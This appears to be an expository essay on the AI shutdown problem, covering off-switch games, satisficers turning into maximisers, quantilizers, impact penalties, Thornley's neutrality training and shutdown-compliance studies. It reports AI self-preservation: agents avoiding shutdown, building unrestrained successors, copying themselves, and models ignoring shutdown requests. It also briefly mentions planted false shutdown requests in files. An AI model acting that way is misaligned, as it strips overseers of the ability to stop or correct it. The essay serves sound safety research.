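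Yudkowsky has objected that an agent could learn all it can from watching people, after which it would have no more reason to defer than an agent with a fixed goal. Russell's side can answer that an agent does no harm by acting on what people want if it has learned this correctly. But it will learn the wrong thing if the designers' list of possible preferences omits the owner's wish to stay on good terms with the workshop next door. The agent will become certain of one of the preferences on the list and treat her attempt to stop it from taking the neighbour's wire as a mistake. It will then see the least reason to leave the off switch alone when she most needs it.

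Designers can make this less likely by having the agent consider many possible preferences and preventing it from ever becoming completely certain. They would also have to describe correctly how people's choices reveal their preferences. If the agent treats every choice as deliberate, then when the owner forgets to order clips, it may conclude that she wants to run out.

The owner may also know less than the agent. Suppose a private report makes the agent 95 per cent sure the order is good, but the owner hasn't seen it and would refuse. Acting is then worth 8.5 and deferring is worth nothing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later paper co-written by Russell, shows that an agent with private information may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. The agent could show the owner the report, but if the evidence is too complicated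 for her to check, as in Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence, seeing it may not change her decision.

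## Whether a non-maximising agent would stay that way

A restrained agent could lose its restraint by rewriting itself, by handing its work to a system without the same limits, or through further training that rewards results. An agent that can write software can create a different agent, so the rule that restrains its ordinary choices must also cover the choice to do that.

### Armstrong's argument

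In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself is probably as dangerous as a maximiser. His satisficer has a utility function U and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its level is 9, it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. His argument rests on an inequality:

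E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer for U exists].

A satisficer sometimes passes up the option with the highest expected utility, so whatever its plan, it should do at least as well by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser decide what to do. If the plan is complicated and turning itself into a maximiser is simple, this is also easier than carrying out the plan. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents would penalise it for being a maximiser.

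Suppose the workshop agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.90 chance of delivering Friday's clips. An ordinary order has a 0.92 chance, and creating a maximiser has a 0.99 chance. The inequality holds, but both plans pass, so the agent's criterion gives it no reason to prefer the one with the higher chance. The argument shows that the agent is permitted to create a maximiser, but not that it has to. As with the barcode trick, what it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

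| Rule for choosing among acceptable plans | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Take the first one found | Depends on the order of the search |
| Take the one most likely to succeed | Creates the maximiser |
| Take the one that needs least work | Creates the maximiser if that is easier than ordering |
| Pick at random | Creates the maximiser occasionally |
| Take the one closest to the clerk's usual practice | Places the order |

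Picking at random is riskier here than with most harmful plans, because the agent can't undo the choice once it has become a maximiser.

If no ordinary plan is acceptable, the agent has to create the maximiser, where before it was only allowed to. This happens if a strike cuts the order's chance of success to 0.88, or if the owner raises the required level to 0.95. Designers could reduce this risk by always counting "report that the target is out of reach" as an acceptable plan.

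A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case where an agent misses its target because it is a satisficer. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns that down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and so expects 9 before the toss, which means Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser.

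But Sally only needs to commit to refusing the first prize. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer which chooses whole strategies in advance would refuse it without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would often behave like a maximiser anyway. That is true in the game show, where only one strategy reaches 9. If many strategies reach the required level, the agent can still use its original rule to choose among them.

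A third suggestion was to give the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Armstrong replied, correctly, that this agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. But the upper limit still gives it a reason to refuse to become a clip maximiser, which would make far too many clips, whereas a minimum level alone would allow that change.

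An agent can also create a maximiser without exceeding an upper limit on its expected total. Suppose the workshop wants an average of 10 crates, and a maximiser would bring in 200. An agent that creates the maximiser 5 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected total of 0.05 × 200 = 10. The aspiration algorithm of Dima and colleagues guarantees only the expected total, so its additional safety criteria would have to exclude this plan.

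### The same test for quantilizers and impact penalties

A quantilizer has no preference for remaining a quantilizer. If replacing itself with a maximiser scores highest on its proxy objective, the only safeguard is that action's low probability in the base distribution. Suppose the clerk hands her ordering over to new software one time in 1,000, and the base distribution describes this only as "install a purchasing program". The agent might then install a maximiser as that program, and with q = 0.01 it could do so as often as one time in ten.

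The clerk would have chosen ordinary software, so the base distribution needs enough detail to tell the programs apart. If it gives installing a maximiser a probability of one in a billion, the quantilizer will install one with a probability of at most one in ten million. The guarantee therefore covers creating other systems, but only if the designers can estimate how likely a careful person would be to create each kind.

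An agent with an impact penalty is in a different position because it maximises its reward minus the penalty. In the earlier example, filling an ordinary order was worth 0.97 to the agent and seizing the warehouse next door was worth 0.5. If the agent removed its penalty, it would later seize the warehouse, which it now ranks below filling the order, so it has a reason to keep the penalty.

This agent keeps its restraint when it can rewrite itself, but loses it when it can delegate to Armstrong's second machine, which does the seizing for it. Suppose building the machine incurs a single penalty of 2, after which it earns the agent 1.5 a week with no further penalty. Over four weeks the agent gets 4 × 1.5 − 2 = 4 by building it, and 4 × 0.97 = 3.88 by filling orders itself. An agent that looks at least four weeks ahead will build the machine, because there is no total it would accept as enough.

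### Agents that value restraint

Armstrong's satisficer is restrained only by its rule for choosing, while its utility function counts paperclips. A designer could instead make restraint part of what the agent values. If the agent would rather let the workshop run short than cause an extreme plan to be carried out, it ranks the 0.92 order above the 0.99 maximiser. It then has a reason to preserve its restraint, because an agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to protect them.

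This works only if the criterion also applies to later versions of the agent, because a rule about its present self would leave it free to become something else. Above all, the criterion has to cover the acts of systems that the agent builds, buys, instructs or helps to train. Otherwise, an agent that avoids taking the neighbour's wire itself can still build a machine that takes it.

The criterion can also be too broad. An agent that wants as few unrestrained systems in the world as possible would have a reason to sabotage other people's. It would also create a maximiser itself if that would stop three rival firms from creating theirs. Forbidding the agent to contribute to such systems avoids this, but almost any work helps other systems a little. Designers would have to specify how much foreseeable help is too much, and apply the limit to the agent's whole task so that many small contributions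 can't add up to a large one.

An agent with a well-specified criterion of this kind would have a reason to stay restrained, so restraint isn't inherently unstable. But a poorly specified criterion would be just as stable, and the agent might resist designers who tried to fix it unless the criterion also allowed for correction.

### Agents with no preference about shutdown

Designers may find it easier to specify restraint about shutdown, because they can observe how long a system runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is the whole course of events until the agent is shut down. The agent prefers a good week's work to a bad one, but has no preference between any one-week trajectory and any two-week trajectory. Here, preferring an option means choosing it reliably, and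 having no preference means choosing at random.

Thornley had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of being off. An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it likes the two outcomes equally, and a slight improvement to either would make it prefer that one. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between them, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, it still prefers neither after a small improvement.

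Making shutdown attractive is simpler, but it defeats the purpose of building the agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose rewards are zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, so it does no useful work.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality. A neutral agent never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely and another less likely. In one test question, a language model has to draft a mayor's speech, which will get a score from 0 to 10. The model can spend time changing when it is likely to be shut down, but this will make the speech worse.

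| Choice | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score gives up a point to change the odds of when it will be shut down. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each shutdown time. Giving up the point lowers the score from 4 to 3 in one case and from 9 to 8 in the other, so it leaves the odds alone. It behaves as if it could not affect when it will be shut down.

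### Training neutral agents

The training method works by making repetition less rewarding. The agent attempts the same task many times, and on attempt i it gets a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of what it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

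Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run on its first two attempts. If it does as well as possible on its third attempt, its reward is 0.9¹ = 0.9 for another short run and 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, for a long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as it can on the run it chooses.

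In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a small grid with a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins well and to vary the length of their runs. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested neural-network agents on grids that had not appeared in training. Agents trained only to collect coins scored 0 on a neutrality scale from 0 to 1, while those trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The second group also collected a larger share of the coins available for the run length they chose, perhaps because their randomness kept them from memorising the training grids.

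Cullen and colleagues also trained language models. The table combines their first results with those in a later version of the study.

| Model | What it could do | How often without neutrality training | How often with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Influence a human overseer to gain time | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pay to make a later shutdown likelier | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pay to make a later shutdown likelier | 42% | 23% |

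The comparison model in the first row was trained only for coins, and the comparison models in the other two rows had no extra training. The last two rows give average probabilities over 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech. The training questions offered only guaranteed outcomes, so the models had extended what they learned to choices under risk.

They hadn't extended it completely. A model with a 30 per cent chance of paying at each of ten independent opportunities has about a 97 per cent chance of paying at least once. But paying was the most likely answer on fewer than 1 per cent of the questions, so a developer could remove most of the remaining risk by always taking the model's most likely answer.

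### Objections to neutrality

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance too much. He points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. Suppose a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run yields one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4, while an agent that chooses the length at random averages 3. If the second coin were worth 400, the ordinary agent would get 400 and the random one would average 201. The experiments' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

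Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss from neutrality is also smaller when the agent can't directly choose how long it runs. In the speech example, neutrality lowers the expected score by half a point. An owner who wants a long run can also schedule one, so the loss occurs mainly on tasks where the agent has to decide how long to continue. Researchers have not yet measured this loss on realistic work.

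Thorstad instead favours an AI that prefers to keep working unless someone asks it to stop, much as his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's earlier proof assumes that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad argues that an agent which respects people's wishes would also care about the tampering itself. That seems right, but Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent. He expects neutrality to be easier to instil than respect for people's wishes, but nobody has tested this. Commenters on an earlier version of his proposal, *The shutdown problem*, doubted that developers could instil neutrality, and one guessed that any such absolute constraint would be crippling.

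Another worry is that agents will fill the gaps in their preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell suggested. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against their claim that agents with gaps follow strategies worse than an available alternative. But these theorems concern whether an agent has a reason to change, and developers might still remove the gaps through training.

Neutrality also permits some ways of avoiding shutdown. When influencing shutdown carried no penalty, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent between doing so and not. When influencing shutdown raised the score for every length of run, the model tended to choose it. More computers would help with most tasks however long the agent runs, so a neutral agent might acquire them even if they also made it harder to switch off. The trained Llama model had the opposite fault, and tended to avoid influencing shutdown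 even when this improved its work at every length.

Delegation is also a problem here. If the agent values clips made after its own shutdown, it has a reason to make a copy that carries on working, because the copy would add to the total whether the agent stops this week or next. Designers could count a trajectory as over only when all of the agent's copies and successors have stopped, but they would then have to track them all to reward the agent correctly.

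### Training for results

Developers can remove restraint without meaning to, because training on results doesn't reward an agent for stopping at "good enough". Suppose the workshop agent usually places the ordinary order, which succeeds with probability 0.92, but one time in about 1,000 it creates a maximiser, which succeeds with probability 0.99. Its developers reward it whenever the clips arrive, and each round of training makes a plan more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. The odds of creating a maximiser then rise by a factor of 0.99/0.92, or about 1.08, each round, and after 94 rounds the two plans are about equally common. Both plans meet the agent's 0.90 level throughout, but training still favours the one that succeeds more often.

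Developers can counter this by penalising the unwanted plan. If they subtract 1 whenever they catch the agent creating a maximiser, they need to catch it only slightly more than 7 per cent of the time for the ordinary order to score higher. But the same training would also favour versions of the plan that they don't catch. Competition gives a firm a further reason to relax the restraint if its restrained agent does less work, just as it gives the firm a reason to replace tools with agents.

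The closest evidence comes from the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained only for coins. On 1,000 test questions, the language model trained this way chose to delay shutdown every time, while the model trained for neutrality did so 436 times. Training for results can therefore produce a strong preference for running longer when longer runs earn more. However, the questions always made delay worthwhile, and the experiment didn't start with a restrained model. A direct test would train a neutral model further for score alone and measure how quickly its neutrality disappears, but none of these studies does that.

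Current commercial models have been trained heavily on results, but most of them usually stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of software tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Of the responses that didn't comply, 12 to 26 per cent, depending on the setting, gave the task's priority as the reason.

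We would expect that reason if training on results weakened restraint, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and the study didn't compare different kinds of training. The low overall rates suggest that training on results doesn't inevitably remove restraint. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which may be enough to offset any pressure from training on results.

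An agent that shows restraint in training may still lose it in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that training leaves open how an agent values states it has never met. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a second function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent with the second function will avoid shutdown. If all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, at most half of sufficiently patient agents would accept shutdown.

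Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, much as he rejected Turner and colleagues' way of counting goals, because he thinks trained models apply what they have learned to similar situations. The shutdown tests suggest that models do this unevenly. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, failed to comply with 0.9 per cent of requests on one set of software tasks and 11.7 per cent on another. When it had no way to check that requests were genuine, the second figure rose to 47.5 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also planted false shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work. Qwen ignored all 32, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26.
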